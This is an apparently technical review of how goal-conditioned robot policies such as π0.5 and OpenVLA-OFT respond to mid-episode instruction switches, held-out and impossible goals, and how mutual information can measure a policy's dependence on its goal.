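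Policies that predict several actions at a time may still have some queued when the goal changes. The experimenter discards these because they were predicted for the old goal. Policies that store earlier images or predictions need their memory cleared too. The agent should also get the same number of steps after every switch, no matter how late in the episode it happens.

Testing several switching times is important because success can drop sharply from one to another. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) switched instructions at a shallow, a middle and a deep point of each task, with 100 simulated episodes at each. When the new instruction was to pick up a different object, π0.5's success rate averaged 29.0%, with a standard deviation of 50.2 points across the three times. The only rates that fit these figures are 87%, 0% and 0%.

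### Success after later switches

*DERAIL* (2026) reports the most detailed results, covering three VLAs and two world-action models. On LIBERO's Goal suite, each policy followed a source instruction for a set number of steps, then had up to 300 steps to complete a target task. The researchers ran all 90 ordered pairs of tasks once at each switching time. Their videos show 20 steps per second, so a switch at step 10 comes half a second into the episode.

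They also built a scene in CALVIN, another robot simulator, with three colored blocks and a button. Each episode started from a saved state in which the arm was partway toward one object, and the policy received only the target instruction, never a source instruction. They ran 240 episodes for each range of starting points, which they describe as steps on a 30-step path to that object.

| Policy | LIBERO, step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | Steps 15–21 | Steps 21–27 |
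|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

On LIBERO, delaying the goal change by three quarters of a second, from step 10 to step 25, cut π0.5's success rate from 90.0% to 34.4%. With 90 episodes, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Five runs at step 25 with different random seeds had success rates between 27.8% and 36.7%. OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its ability to change task within the first half second.

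Two earlier studies found similar failures on the same suite. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched to each of the other tasks at sampled points in each episode and ran each combination ten times. π0.5 completed the new task in 40.3% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 25.2%, although both succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks. In *SwitchVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the switch relative to the robot's contact with the object. π0 succeeded in 92.3% of episodes with no switch, 40.7% with a switch before contact, 8.3% during contact and 10.2% afterward. Their scoring also required the robot to deal properly with the first task, for example by putting back an object it was holding. The new instruction didn't include this requirement, so the figures for later switches may understate how often π0 pursued the new goal.

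### What the robots do instead

*DERAIL* uses the term "trajectory hijacking" for when the robot's movement is drawn toward a task other than the target. The hijacking is full if the robot completes the other task and partial if it only drifts toward it. In one switch from a bowl task to turning on the stove, the robot completed the bowl task, and in another it only drifted toward the bowl. The other task is often the source task, which the robot had before the switch, but it can be any task whose usual path runs near the gripper.

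To measure full capture, the researchers ran a version of the CALVIN test in which the robots followed a source instruction before the switch to the target. When the switch came at steps 3–9, π0 never completed a wrong task in the episodes where it failed at the target. When the switch came at steps 21–27, it completed one in 31.4% of failures. Over all switching times, OpenVLA-OFT completed a wrong task in 17.5% of its failures, π0.5 in 14.6% and Fast-WAM in 1.3%.

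Most failures therefore ended with no task completed, whereas in LIBERO's Object suite, robots with swapped instructions usually did the old task competently. Some of the remaining failures were partial captures, but others may have been ordinary fumbling, and telling them apart would require a record of attempts.

### Asking the robot to stop

A robot may fail to switch tasks only because the second task is hard to do from its current position. Stopping should be easy from any position, so *DERAIL* also changed the instruction to "remain still".

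Researchers first added 100 examples to OpenVLA-OFT's training data in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move for 20 steps. They then started each of the ten Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" at one of five times, for 50 episodes in total. The gripper traveled 7.9 cm on average in the next 20 steps. After 100 steps, it was on average 23.2 cm from its position at the switch, and at least 10 cm away in every episode. When the gripper was already close to an object, the robot tended to go on to grasp it.

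This result shows that the training didn't produce a robot that stops on request, but it doesn't show that the robot failed because it was mid-task. To show that, the same robot would have to hold still when given the instruction at the start of an episode, and all 50 episodes began with another task. Jang and colleagues retrained GR00T in a similar way and got better results, but they gave their blank instructions at the start of an episode.

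### Why the old goal can't be the cause

It is tempting to say that such a robot is still pursuing its old goal. For a policy without memory, this can't be literally true. The policy chooses its actions from π(a | s, g), so once the queue is empty, the old goal is no longer stored anywhere. If the switch happens in state s, then

P(success after a switch to g′ in s) = P(success when starting in s with g′)

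Chen and colleagues define success after a switch with the same expression as success from a fresh start in that state, and the old goal doesn't appear in it. The old goal can affect what happens next only through the state the agent reached while pursuing it, such as a gripper near the cup or a half-open drawer. The argument doesn't apply to policies with memory, or to language-model agents that still have the old instruction in their context.

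In the CALVIN test, π0.5 failed in 94.2% of episodes from the middle range, although it had never received the competing instruction. The same team also chose 42 starting positions in LIBERO's Goal suite where the arm was much closer to some tasks' usual paths than to others, and gave all ten instructions from each position. With no switch of instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 74.0% of episodes, π0 in 30.2% and OpenVLA-OFT in 25.5%.

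To find out which part of the state matters, the researchers started OpenVLA-OFT with its arm partway toward a bowl and gave it the instruction "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. It still did so in 17 when they masked everything in the camera images except the robot and the bowl, so it needed to see little more than its gripper near the bowl. When they instead started the arm 5 or 10 cm above its normal starting position, it never lifted the bowl. In all 40 of those trials, the gripper ended nearest to the path for turning on the stove, which is only one of this policy's defaults from the normal starting position. A robot's default behavior can therefore change during an episode as its arm moves.

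Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Each demonstration has a single instruction throughout, so a gripper just above the bowl almost always appears with an instruction about the bowl. From then on, the image predicts the next action, and training does little to make the network use the instruction. On the Goal suite, the tabletop doesn't reveal the task at first, but the robot's movement provides a visual cue within about a second.

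### Ruling out other explanations

Failure after a late switch can have several causes besides a misleading cue, and each needs its own control.

Running the test with and without discarding the queue of planned actions controls for the effect of stored plans. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) did this for changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise. X-VLA, which carries out 20 actions before it processes a new image, succeeded 4.7 points less often without its queue, because the old plan was still a good one. After a change of goal, the same queue would carry the robot toward the wrong object. *DERAIL* emptied the queue at every switch and cleared LingBot-VA's memory, so stored plans can't explain its results.

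If an episode has a fixed length, a later switch leaves fewer steps for the new task, so the agent can fail because it runs out of time. Pakdamansavoji measured this effect by returning robots to their starting position partway through an instruction. One policy, 3D Diffuser Actor, did 12.4 points worse than in a run that had the same changed view from the start. When both runs had the same number of steps left, the gap shrank to 1.3 points. The LIBERO tests allowed up to 300 steps after every switch. In 148 successful π0.5 episodes with a switch at step 25, the new task took 130 steps on average, so the limit probably caused few failures.

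A robot may fail after a mid-episode change because the new instruction is hard regardless of when it arrives. To isolate the effect of timing, Pakdamansavoji compared pairs of runs with identical actions up to the start of an instruction. One run received the revised instruction at that point, and the other received it once the robot was moving. The later revision lowered success by 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4) in a small exploratory set of 230 cases. Both runs had the same overall step limit, so part of the difference may be due to the second run having fewer steps left to carry out the new instruction.

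A robot trained to fetch the bowl from a normal starting position may never have seen its gripper beside the cup while the instruction was "bowl". If the instruction changes to "bowl" at that point, the robot could fail because it hasn't learned what to do from there, even if it has no tendency to go for the cup. Chen and colleagues assume that their policies are competent and attribute failures to poor steering, but they assume competence only in states from each task's own demonstrations. Many switches happen outside those states.

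The usual control is to return the robot to a familiar state while keeping the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues moved the arm, and any relevant displaced objects, back to a state from which the policy could continue normally. This raised π0.5's success rate after a switch from 35.5% to 92.7% without retraining, close to the 97.8% it achieved with no switch. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot that had carried out three batches of actions for the wrong task completed the corrected task in 7% of episodes, compared with 91% when it first retraced its movements.

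These results show that the robots could do the new task and respond to its instruction from a better position. But moving the gripper away from the old object removes both the misleading cue and the unfamiliarity. To separate them, an experimenter could compare two sets of states that are equally far from the target task's usual path, with the gripper near another task's object in only one set. If unfamiliarity causes the failures, the robot should fail about equally often in both sets. If the nearby object causes them, the robot should fail more often when the gripper is near that object, and it should fail by moving toward it.

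### Counterfactual action steering

As in the cue conflicts that Fang and colleagues studied, the new instruction might be having the right effect, but too weakly. *DERAIL* introduces a method called counterfactual action steering that tests this after a switch. From the same image, the program predicts an action under the target instruction (a_target) and another under the instruction for each competing task j (a_j). It then exaggerates the difference:

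a = a_target + Σ_j (λ / d_j)(a_target − a_j)

Here d_j is the average distance from the gripper to the 30 nearest points on the demonstrated paths for task j, and λ sets the overall strength. The sum includes only tasks whose paths are close to the gripper (within 10 cm by default), and closer tasks count for more. The program caps each weight at 0.6 and leaves the command to open or close the gripper unchanged.

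Suppose the old target, a red block, is to the left and the new one, a blue block, is to the right. The gripper would move 2 cm left under "red" and 0.5 cm left under "blue", so the new instruction shifts the movement 1.5 cm to the right. With λ = 0.03 and a distance of 6 cm (0.06 m), the weight is 0.5. The program therefore adds half the shift, 0.75 cm, to the movement under "blue", and the gripper moves 0.25 cm right, toward the blue block.

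With only one rival task, steering against it uses Fang and colleagues' guidance formula with ω = 1 + λ / d_j, but compares the instruction with the rival task's instruction instead of with no instruction. When π0.5's instruction changed at step 25 on LIBERO, the training-free version of their guidance raised success from 34.4% to 41.1%, and steering against rival tasks raised it to 44.4%.

The gains were much larger on CALVIN. In the middle range, π0.5's success rate rose from 5.8% to 54.6% and π0's from 6.7% to 45.4%. On a real robot arm, π0 had to switch between lifting a red block and a blue one, with 20 trials in each of four conditions. It succeeded in 2 to 7 trials per condition without steering and in 10 to 15 with steering.

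Like that guidance, steering can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. The rise to 54.6% therefore means that the target instruction was still affecting π0.5's actions in many episodes that it would otherwise have failed. The researchers ran several controls with π0 in the same CALVIN range to check that the direction of the correction was responsible:

| Change to π0's action | Success |
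|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Full steering | 45.4% |
| Steering, rescaled to the size of the original action | 42.5% |
| Steering against the old task only, with a fixed weight | 35.4% |
| Steering against a randomly chosen other task | 22.9% |
| Original action made 1.5 to 3 times larger | 0.4–2.9% |
| Correction reversed | 0.0% |

Larger movements alone made π0 worse, and reversing the correction eliminated the model's remaining successes. Rescaling the steered action had little effect, so most of the gain came from the action's direction.

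The method supplies some information that the policy lacks, because the program has a list of possible tasks and their usual paths. The version that uses only the old instruction is a cleaner test of what the policy's own predictions contain, and it still raised success by almost 29 points. Steering also moves the gripper away from the old object into more familiar states, which may account for some of the gain.

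Steering still failed in nearly half of π0.5's episodes. In some states, the actions predicted under four different instructions were almost identical, which left little difference for steering to amplify. Other measurements suggest where the goal information weakens. OpenVLA-OFT's visual attention shifts less with a new instruction once a task is under way, and inside π0.5 the differences between tasks fade mainly in the part that generates actions.

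### Training on changed goals

If single-instruction demonstrations cause the problem, adding examples in which the goal changes should reduce it. Chen and colleagues generated such examples by using a short movement to connect a state from one task to a demonstration of another. Training on these examples raised π0.5's success rate after switches on LIBERO by 8.8 points, and further training on the model's own successful switches brought the gain to about 11 points. In a real kitchen set-up, the full set of generated examples raised success after switches from 33% to 73%, while success on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%. Before any training in that kitchen, π0.5 succeeded after only 7% of switches, but this isn't evidence about switching because it could rarely do the separate tasks.

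*DERAIL* adapted the first stage of this method and reports weaker results. The adaptation raised π0.5's success at step 25 from 34.4% to 38.9% and didn't help at step 40. Training on successful episodes collected with steering worked better. On CALVIN's earliest range, it raised π0.5's success without steering from 23.3% to 57.1%, while training on the same number of successes collected without steering raised it to 32.5%.

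These gains support the explanation based on training data, but they don't show how the new examples helped. The examples pair mid-task states with a different instruction, which could teach the network to keep using instructions throughout a task. They also give it practice at the target task from those states, which would help even if it had been using instructions all along.

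## Testing goals the agent was not trained on

A robot could pass many goal-swap tests by memorizing ten instructions and a movement for each. Its goal input would control its behavior for those ten, but an eleventh instruction might have no useful effect. Experimenters check for this with held-out goals, which are goals or goal-scene pairings that did not occur in training.

### Four kinds of held-out goal

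Suppose the cup-and-bowl robot knows only the words "cup" and "bowl", and that in training its blue room always went with "cup".

| Held-out goal | Example | Success means | Failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal, new words | "mug" for "cup" | the robot can interpret the new word, or doesn't need it | the new word misled or disrupted it |
| Familiar goal, untrained scene | "bowl" in the blue room | the word outweighs the scene | the scene outweighs the word, or the robot can't fetch a bowl there |
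| Wholly new goal | "spoon" | the robot can link a new word to a new object and pick it up | missing skill, misreading or disregard |
| Impossible goal | "cup" when there is no cup | the robot stops or reports the problem | it does another task or keeps trying |

A robot may fail at a new goal because it lacks the skill, misreads the instruction or ignores it, and each explanation needs a different control. The experimenter can test for skill by keeping the physical task the same but removing the competing object or adding a few demonstrations. They can test for misreading by asking for the same goal in words from training, if there are any. They can test whether the robot ignores instructions by giving it several others from the same starting state. If it does the same thing every time, it is ignoring the words, but if it goes to a different wrong object for each request, it is more likely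 misreading them.

### New words for a familiar goal

If a robot succeeds less often when its instruction is reworded, the new words must have misled or disrupted it. The physical task is unchanged, so missing skill can't explain the drop, and a robot that ignored the instruction would do equally well with any wording.

The public LIBERO versions of OpenVLA were trained on one fixed sentence per task, and standard tests repeat those sentences exactly. Li and colleagues had a language model reword them while keeping the objects, spatial relations and goal the same. Using one such rewording per episode caused the 38.0-point loss mentioned earlier for base OpenVLA on Spatial. In a breakdown by type, replacing individual words lowered the score by 14.8 points, typos and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0.

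One of the researchers judged that 32% of the rewordings changed the task, but excluding these left each drop in performance within its original margin of error. Similarity to the training sentence predicted which rewordings reduced performance most, while the researcher's judgments did not. Base OpenVLA therefore seems to depend on the form of the sentence as well as its meaning.

The loss also depends on who writes the paraphrases. On LIBERO's Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT lost nothing with Xie and Alanwar's paraphrases and 10.4 points with those of Li and colleagues. It lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that also changes the names of objects. Success rates on LIBERO-Para also vary widely between policies, from 51% to 82% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026).

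### Robust to rewording, or not reading

A robot that ignores its instruction and looks only at the wall will fetch the cup from the blue room whether the instruction is "cup", "mug" or "drinking vessel", so it will appear perfectly robust in a paraphrase test.

Li and colleagues' wrong-instruction results show how much a paraphrase could cost. If a paraphrase is no worse for the robot than another task's instruction, then

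largest possible paraphrase cost = success with the right instruction − success with a wrong one

On Object, rewording the instruction could lower OpenVLA-OFT's success by at most 98.0 − 96.4, or 1.6 points. The policy could hardly fail a paraphrase test there, so passing is almost no evidence of how it handles language. On Goal, all of its success depends on the instruction, so the limit is 100 points. It lost only 10.4, which is better evidence that it can follow most rewordings.

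A policy can also rely on its instruction and still be robust to rewording. On Object, up to 67% of π0.5's success depended on the instruction, but rewording the instruction did not lower its success.

### Training on more wordings

If base OpenVLA fails because it learned only one sentence per task, training on more sentences should help. Li and colleagues trained it further on the same Spatial demonstrations, but with 210 phrasings of the ten instructions. They gave a control policy the same amount of extra training with the original sentences. Each row below gives success on Spatial.

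| Policy | Original sentence | Rewording used in training | Withheld rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base OpenVLA | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Further training, original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Further training, many phrasings | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control policy still lost 32.0 points when the instruction changed, so the improvement came from the variety of sentences rather than the extra training. A second training run gave similar results.

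The policy trained on many phrasings still had a reliance of 97%, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring its instruction. The same training also cut the loss on Goal from 36.8 points to 4.0, and wrong instructions still reduced success on the original task to zero.

The withheld rewordings were in a different style, with polite phrases and filler at the start. They were also easier, since the untouched policy lost 28.0 points on them instead of 38.0. Language models from one company wrote all the sentences, so the result may not extend to the way people talk to robots.

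### Familiar scenes with untrained tasks

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) listed new tasks that a robot could do in LIBERO's existing scenes. It kept 59 after checking in the simulator that the robot could grasp each object and reach each destination. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks but 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | π0.5's success |
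|---|---|---|
| Object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of two similar objects to move | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

The first row combines results for two kinds of held-out goal. On the Object suite, where the newly named items had been targets in other scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 37.7% of episodes. In Spatial scenes, where the new targets were a ramekin and a cookie box that had appeared only in the background, it succeeded in 1.9%.

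Words for destinations apparently control the robot only where its training varied the destination. On the Goal suite, where the same bowl could go on the plate, the stove or the cabinet, Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 followed 97% of swapped instructions. Hou and Zhao's zero came from 13 destination tasks, 12 of which used Spatial scenes, where every training task ended with a bowl on the plate. Their conclusion that π0.5 almost completely ignores words for destinations is therefore too broad.

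The success rates alone don't rule out that the robot lacked the skill, because Hou and Zhao didn't score attempts. When they trained π0.5 on one new task with 56 demonstrations, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, so the robot could learn the movement. But a network trained on a single task can succeed without using the instruction, so this result isn't evidence that it follows instructions.

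Training on several tasks at once was much less successful. Training on five new Spatial tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%. When Hou and Zhao added the rest of the original tasks, success on the new tasks was only 4%. A version trained on all 40 original tasks and 16 of the new ones scored 20.4% across the full set of 59, slightly below π0.5's score before the extra training.

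### Adding instructions the robot could have received

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tried to create this variety on a larger scale without recording more demonstrations. They used a vision-language model to generate instructions for other things the robot could have done at selected points in existing recordings. If the robot put corn in a pot and a plate was also in view, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". A simpler policy, trained to follow short commands such as "move the corn to the plate", then generates the movements. The same image appears in training with several instructions that call for different actions, so the image alone no longer predicts the right action.

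The method produced 500,000 alternative instructions and actions from 60,000 robot-arm recordings. Glossop and colleagues compared a policy trained on these alternatives with an otherwise identical policy trained only on the original data. Each policy attempted six tasks ten times, with and without other objects on the table.

| Training data | Only the task's objects | Other objects present |
|---|---|---|
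| Original | 32 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| With alternative instructions | 35 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

The column without other objects controls for skill. The two policies did about equally well in those scenes, where the image revealed the task, so the gain in crowded scenes probably came from better use of the instruction.

The results for single tasks are less clear. With other objects present, the original policy put a mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked. The policy may put things on plates by default, which would explain those eight successes. The new policy succeeded with the pot in 8 trials, the plate in 4 and the cloth in 2, so it was unreliable.

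Alternative instructions also helped a wheeled robot follow directions such as "move along the benches" in places it had not seen before. Over 27 directions with five trials each, the detailed results add up to 68 successes in 135 trials, compared with 23 for the original policy. This is a gain of 33 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 27%. The robot improved even though human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative instructions in the training data as correct.

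### Wholly new goals

When both the object and the request are new, a success rate mostly measures the hardest step, which is often the grasp. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, therefore also recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object. Their simulated tasks, such as putting one thing on another, included objects that were missing from the robot data used for the final stage of training.

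| Policy | Familiar tasks: approached | Familiar tasks: completed | Both objects new: approached | Both objects new: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on other robot data | 99.0% | 47.6% | 84.7% | 21.5% |
| π0, no earlier robot data | 100% | 68.1% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 39.6% | 17.7% | 3.1% |

The two versions of π0 approached new objects about equally often, but one completed more than three times as many tasks. Most of this difference was in execution rather than in following instructions, which completion rates alone would not show. SpatialVLA failed earlier in the task, rarely reaching the right object.

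A high approach rate can also be misleading, because the basic scenes contained only the object to move and its destination. A robot that always went to the thing it could most easily pick up would do well without using the instruction. When *From Intention to Execution* added other objects to scenes with familiar targets, the first π0's approach rate was still 82.9%, which is better evidence that the instruction guided it. The rate fell to 38.9% when the instructions also described the target indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favorite vegetable.

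Goals given as target positions avoid problems of wording, but they can still lie outside the range used in training. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated arms and hands on recordings from part of a workspace, such as the right side of a table, then tested them elsewhere. Plain behavioral cloning succeeded on 59.5% of goals inside the training range and 21.7% outside it. The paper's method, GOAT, gives more weight to actions that lead to better results and to state-goal pairs whose estimated value is less certain. It succeeded on 90.3% of goals inside the range and 67.9% outside it.

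The drop varied widely between tasks. GOAT reached 99.0% of positions on the untrained side of the workspace but slid an object to only 29.0% of targets that were farther away than in training. Sliding something farther takes a harder push, so those failures may have little to do with how the policy uses its goal.

### Following every path to its end

In a small enough world, an experimenter can test every goal from every starting point. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) did this for agents that move one square at a time on grids of up to 12 by 12. For a fixed goal, an agent without randomness always makes the same move from a given square. Drawing an arrow from each square to the one the agent moves to next gives a map in which every path ends at the goal, at another square where the agent gets stuck, or in a loop.

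Dash drew 7,760 of these maps. In 54.1% of them, a single wrong destination captured at least half of the squares and more than the goal did. In that group, the agents reached the goal from only 7.3% of starting squares, compared with 94.4% in the maps where the goal captured at least three quarters of the squares. The average success rate hides this split between goals the agents nearly always reach and goals they nearly always miss.

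Checking the squares next to the goal is a quick way to predict most failures. Any path to the goal must enter it from a neighboring square, so if no neighbor's arrow points to the goal, the agent will fail from every start. In the main experiment, Dash predicted failure whenever half or fewer of the neighbors' arrows pointed to the goal. This rule identified 93% of the goals with success below 25%, and 92% of its failure predictions were correct.

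An agent can have a captured goal and still respond to its goal input. If it ignored the input, the arrows would be the same for every goal. One of Dash's agents reached one goal from every square, but when it was given another goal, every path ended at one of several wrong destinations. The goal input affected the agent's moves but didn't reliably direct them. Comparing where paths end under different goals can distinguish this kind of error from ignoring the input.

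The agents had trained on goals from the whole grid, so this test didn't use held-out goals. The same maps would work for testing agents on squares that were never used as goals during training. Robots with cameras and continuous movements have too many states to list, so their maps would have to be approximate.

### Impossible goals

An agent cannot succeed at an impossible request, so the experimenter has to decide which behavior to score as correct. For a robot arm, the correct behavior is usually to stop. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also includes requests for a result that is already in place, so the robot has nothing to do.

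*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but rewrote the instructions to be impossible to carry out. Each episode was paired with one with the same starting state and a valid instruction. When an instruction named an absent object or destination, eight VLAs still completed the scene's original task in 64.3% of episodes on average, compared with about 90% with valid instructions.

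In many of the other episodes, the robot evidently still attempted the original task, so they should not be counted as refusals. Hou and colleagues looked at cases from all their types of impossible instruction in which the robot succeeded with the valid instruction but failed the original task with the impossible one. Success with the valid instruction rules out missing skill as the main explanation. The gripper still covered 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, depending on the policy, although results varied a lot between episodes.

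However, an agent that approaches the original object may be following part of its instruction. If it is told to put the bowl on a shelf that doesn't exist, it can still pick up the bowl. Tests in which the object to be moved is absent are easier to interpret.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made goals impossible by changing the scene, not the instruction. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. These examples show that the robot didn't check whether the dressing was there, but not whether the instruction or the rest of the scene sent it to that spot, because both still matched the original task.

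A test of impossible goals also needs possible ones, because otherwise a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hou and colleagues added a prompt asking the robots to check each request and hold back if it was invalid. With this prompt, π0-FAST, a variant of π0, completed the original task 20.8 points less often when the request was impossible, but its success on valid requests fell by 38.8 points, so the prompt had mostly disrupted the model. In navigation, *VLN-NF* (2026) gives agents a "not found" action for absent targets and warns that simply adding this action can make them give up too early.

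### How far a successful test extends

Suppose an agent obeys all 100 held-out goals that an experimenter drew at random from some range. By the Wilson interval, it probably disobeys at most 3.7% of goals in that range. If a fraction f of the goals it later receives are of a kind the test never included, the most that follows is

disobedience rate ≤ (1 − f) × 3.7% + f

With f = 20%, the limit is about 23%. Testing more goals from the original range can reduce the first term, but not f.

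Yang and colleagues trained agents to move a point on a flat surface, mostly toward goals on the upper half of a circle. The ideal rule, which works for any goal, is to move by the difference between the goal's position and the current position. Given clean demonstrations, an agent trained by behavioral cloning learned roughly this rule and also reached goals in the lower half. An agent trained with a more cautious method stayed in the upper half. The two agents behaved similarly on upper-half goals, so testing only those goals could not have shown which one would follow a goal in the lower half.

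They also prove an upper limit on how far an agent can fall short of an expert. One term in it grows with the distance between the state-goal pairs in training and those in the test:

d(T, S) = 2 × max_J |P_T(J) − P_S(J)|

Here P_T(J) and P_S(J) are the probabilities that a test pair and a training pair fall in a set J, and the maximum is over all such sets. The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. The agent may still succeed when the distance is large, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

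For written instructions, it is harder to judge which goals count as similar. π0.5 succeeded with 37.7% of Hou and Zhao's new objects on the Object suite and none of their new destinations, although both sets of instructions changed only a word or two. The result for new objects gave no reason to expect complete failure on new destinations. Held-out goals should therefore vary each part of the instruction that users are likely to vary, with a separate score for each.

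## Measuring mutual information between goals, actions and outcomes

The tests so far compare what an agent did with what its goal called for, so the experimenter needs a way to check whether the agent met each goal. Mutual information doesn't require this check. It measures how much watching an agent reduces uncertainty about its goal, whether the goal is a code, an image or a sentence. A high value means that the agent's behavior depends strongly on its goal, but not necessarily that the agent did what the goal called for.

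### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. Identifying the goal takes one yes-or-no question in the first case and two in the second. If one of two goals has a probability of 90%, the entropy, written H(0.1), is 0.47 bits, because guessing that goal is usually right.

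Mutual information is the average fall in entropy when another variable becomes known:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either one. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influences the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | Y), is the information X gives about Z once Y is known.

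Three of these quantities are useful for studying goals:

- **I(A; G | S)** is the information the goal gives about the action once the state is known.
- **I(S; G)** is the information that the states an agent visits give about its goal.
- **I(O; G)** is the information that the outcome, such as the object a robot fetched, gives about the goal.

### The cup-and-bowl robots in bits

The words "cup" and "bowl" are equally common, so the goal has 1 bit of entropy. Under ordinary conditions, the robot that looks only at the wall fetches the named object in 90% of episodes. An observer who sees it fetch a cup can guess that the word was "cup" and be right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the word. The mutual information between goal and outcome is therefore 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, even though the word has no effect on the robot. If a coin toss chooses the word, seeing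 the object no longer helps the observer guess the word, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives an example with the same structure, in which an output copies one of two correlated inputs. The output still shares information with the input it doesn't copy. When the inputs agree 90% of the time, Ay's formula also gives 0.53 bits for this shared information, which falls to zero once the copied input is known.

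The table below compares four robots. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of them drops anything, and each robot's only action is to choose an object or stand still.

| Robot | I(O; G), ordinary | I(O; G), random word | I(A; G \| S), ordinary | I(A; G \| S), random word | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 100% |
| Looks only at the wall | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
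| Stands still when word and wall disagree | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1 | 50% |
| Fetches the object the word doesn't name | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0% |

The robot that always fetches the wrong object has the same information scores as the obedient one, and the same thing can happen with more goals. If an agent has a list of four equally likely goals, it might always pursue the one after the goal it receives, returning to the top after the last. An observer who knows this rule can always identify the given goal from the outcome, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits, but obedience is 0%. Randomizing the goals doesn't change either figure, because the given goal does determine the outcome. A table of given and achieved goals would reveal the problem.

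The mutual information between state and goal, I(S; G), needs careful interpretation because the state includes the wall color. Under ordinary conditions, the color alone provides 0.53 bits about the word, so I(S; G) is at least 0.53 bits even for a robot that never moves.

Low information is more conclusive than high information, because an agent can't obey often unless its outcomes depend on its goals. If N goals are equally likely and the agent achieves the given goal with probability p, a result called Fano's inequality gives

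I(O; G) ≥ log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

On LIBERO's Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of swapped instructions, so its outcomes carry at least 3.0 bits of information about which instruction it was given, out of a possible 3.3 bits for ten tasks. If an agent's outcomes carried only 1 bit about which of ten goals it was given, it could achieve that goal at most 58% of the time.

### Comparing a policy with its average

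Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, write I(A; G | S) as an average difference between two policies:

I(A; G | S) = E[ Σ_a π(a | s, g) log₂ ( π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s) ) ]

Here π₀ is the policy averaged over goals, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. To estimate the average divergence, an experimenter draws a goal, runs an episode and calculates the divergence at each step, then repeats the process for many episodes. π₀ is a mathematical construction and needn't match the agent's default behavior.

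The result depends on how the experimenter weights the goals in the averaged policy, π₀. Strouse and colleagues weight each goal by its overall frequency, p(g), but the exact formula for mutual information uses its frequency in the current state, p(g | s). The two are equal only when goal and state are independent. For the word-following robot, 90% of the words in a green room are "cup". If the goals are weighted by p(g | s), π₀ fetches the cup 90% of the time in that room, and the average divergence is 0.47 bits. If they are weighted by p(g), π₀ fetches each object half the time, and the average divergence is 1 bit.

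The overall weights are often more useful for testing because they show how much the action would depend on a goal chosen at random in that state. The result differs most from the exact I(A; G | S) partway through an episode. Once a robot's gripper is beside the cup, you can almost infer the goal from its position, so the exact I(A; G | S) is near zero even if the robot would turn around immediately when the goal word changed.

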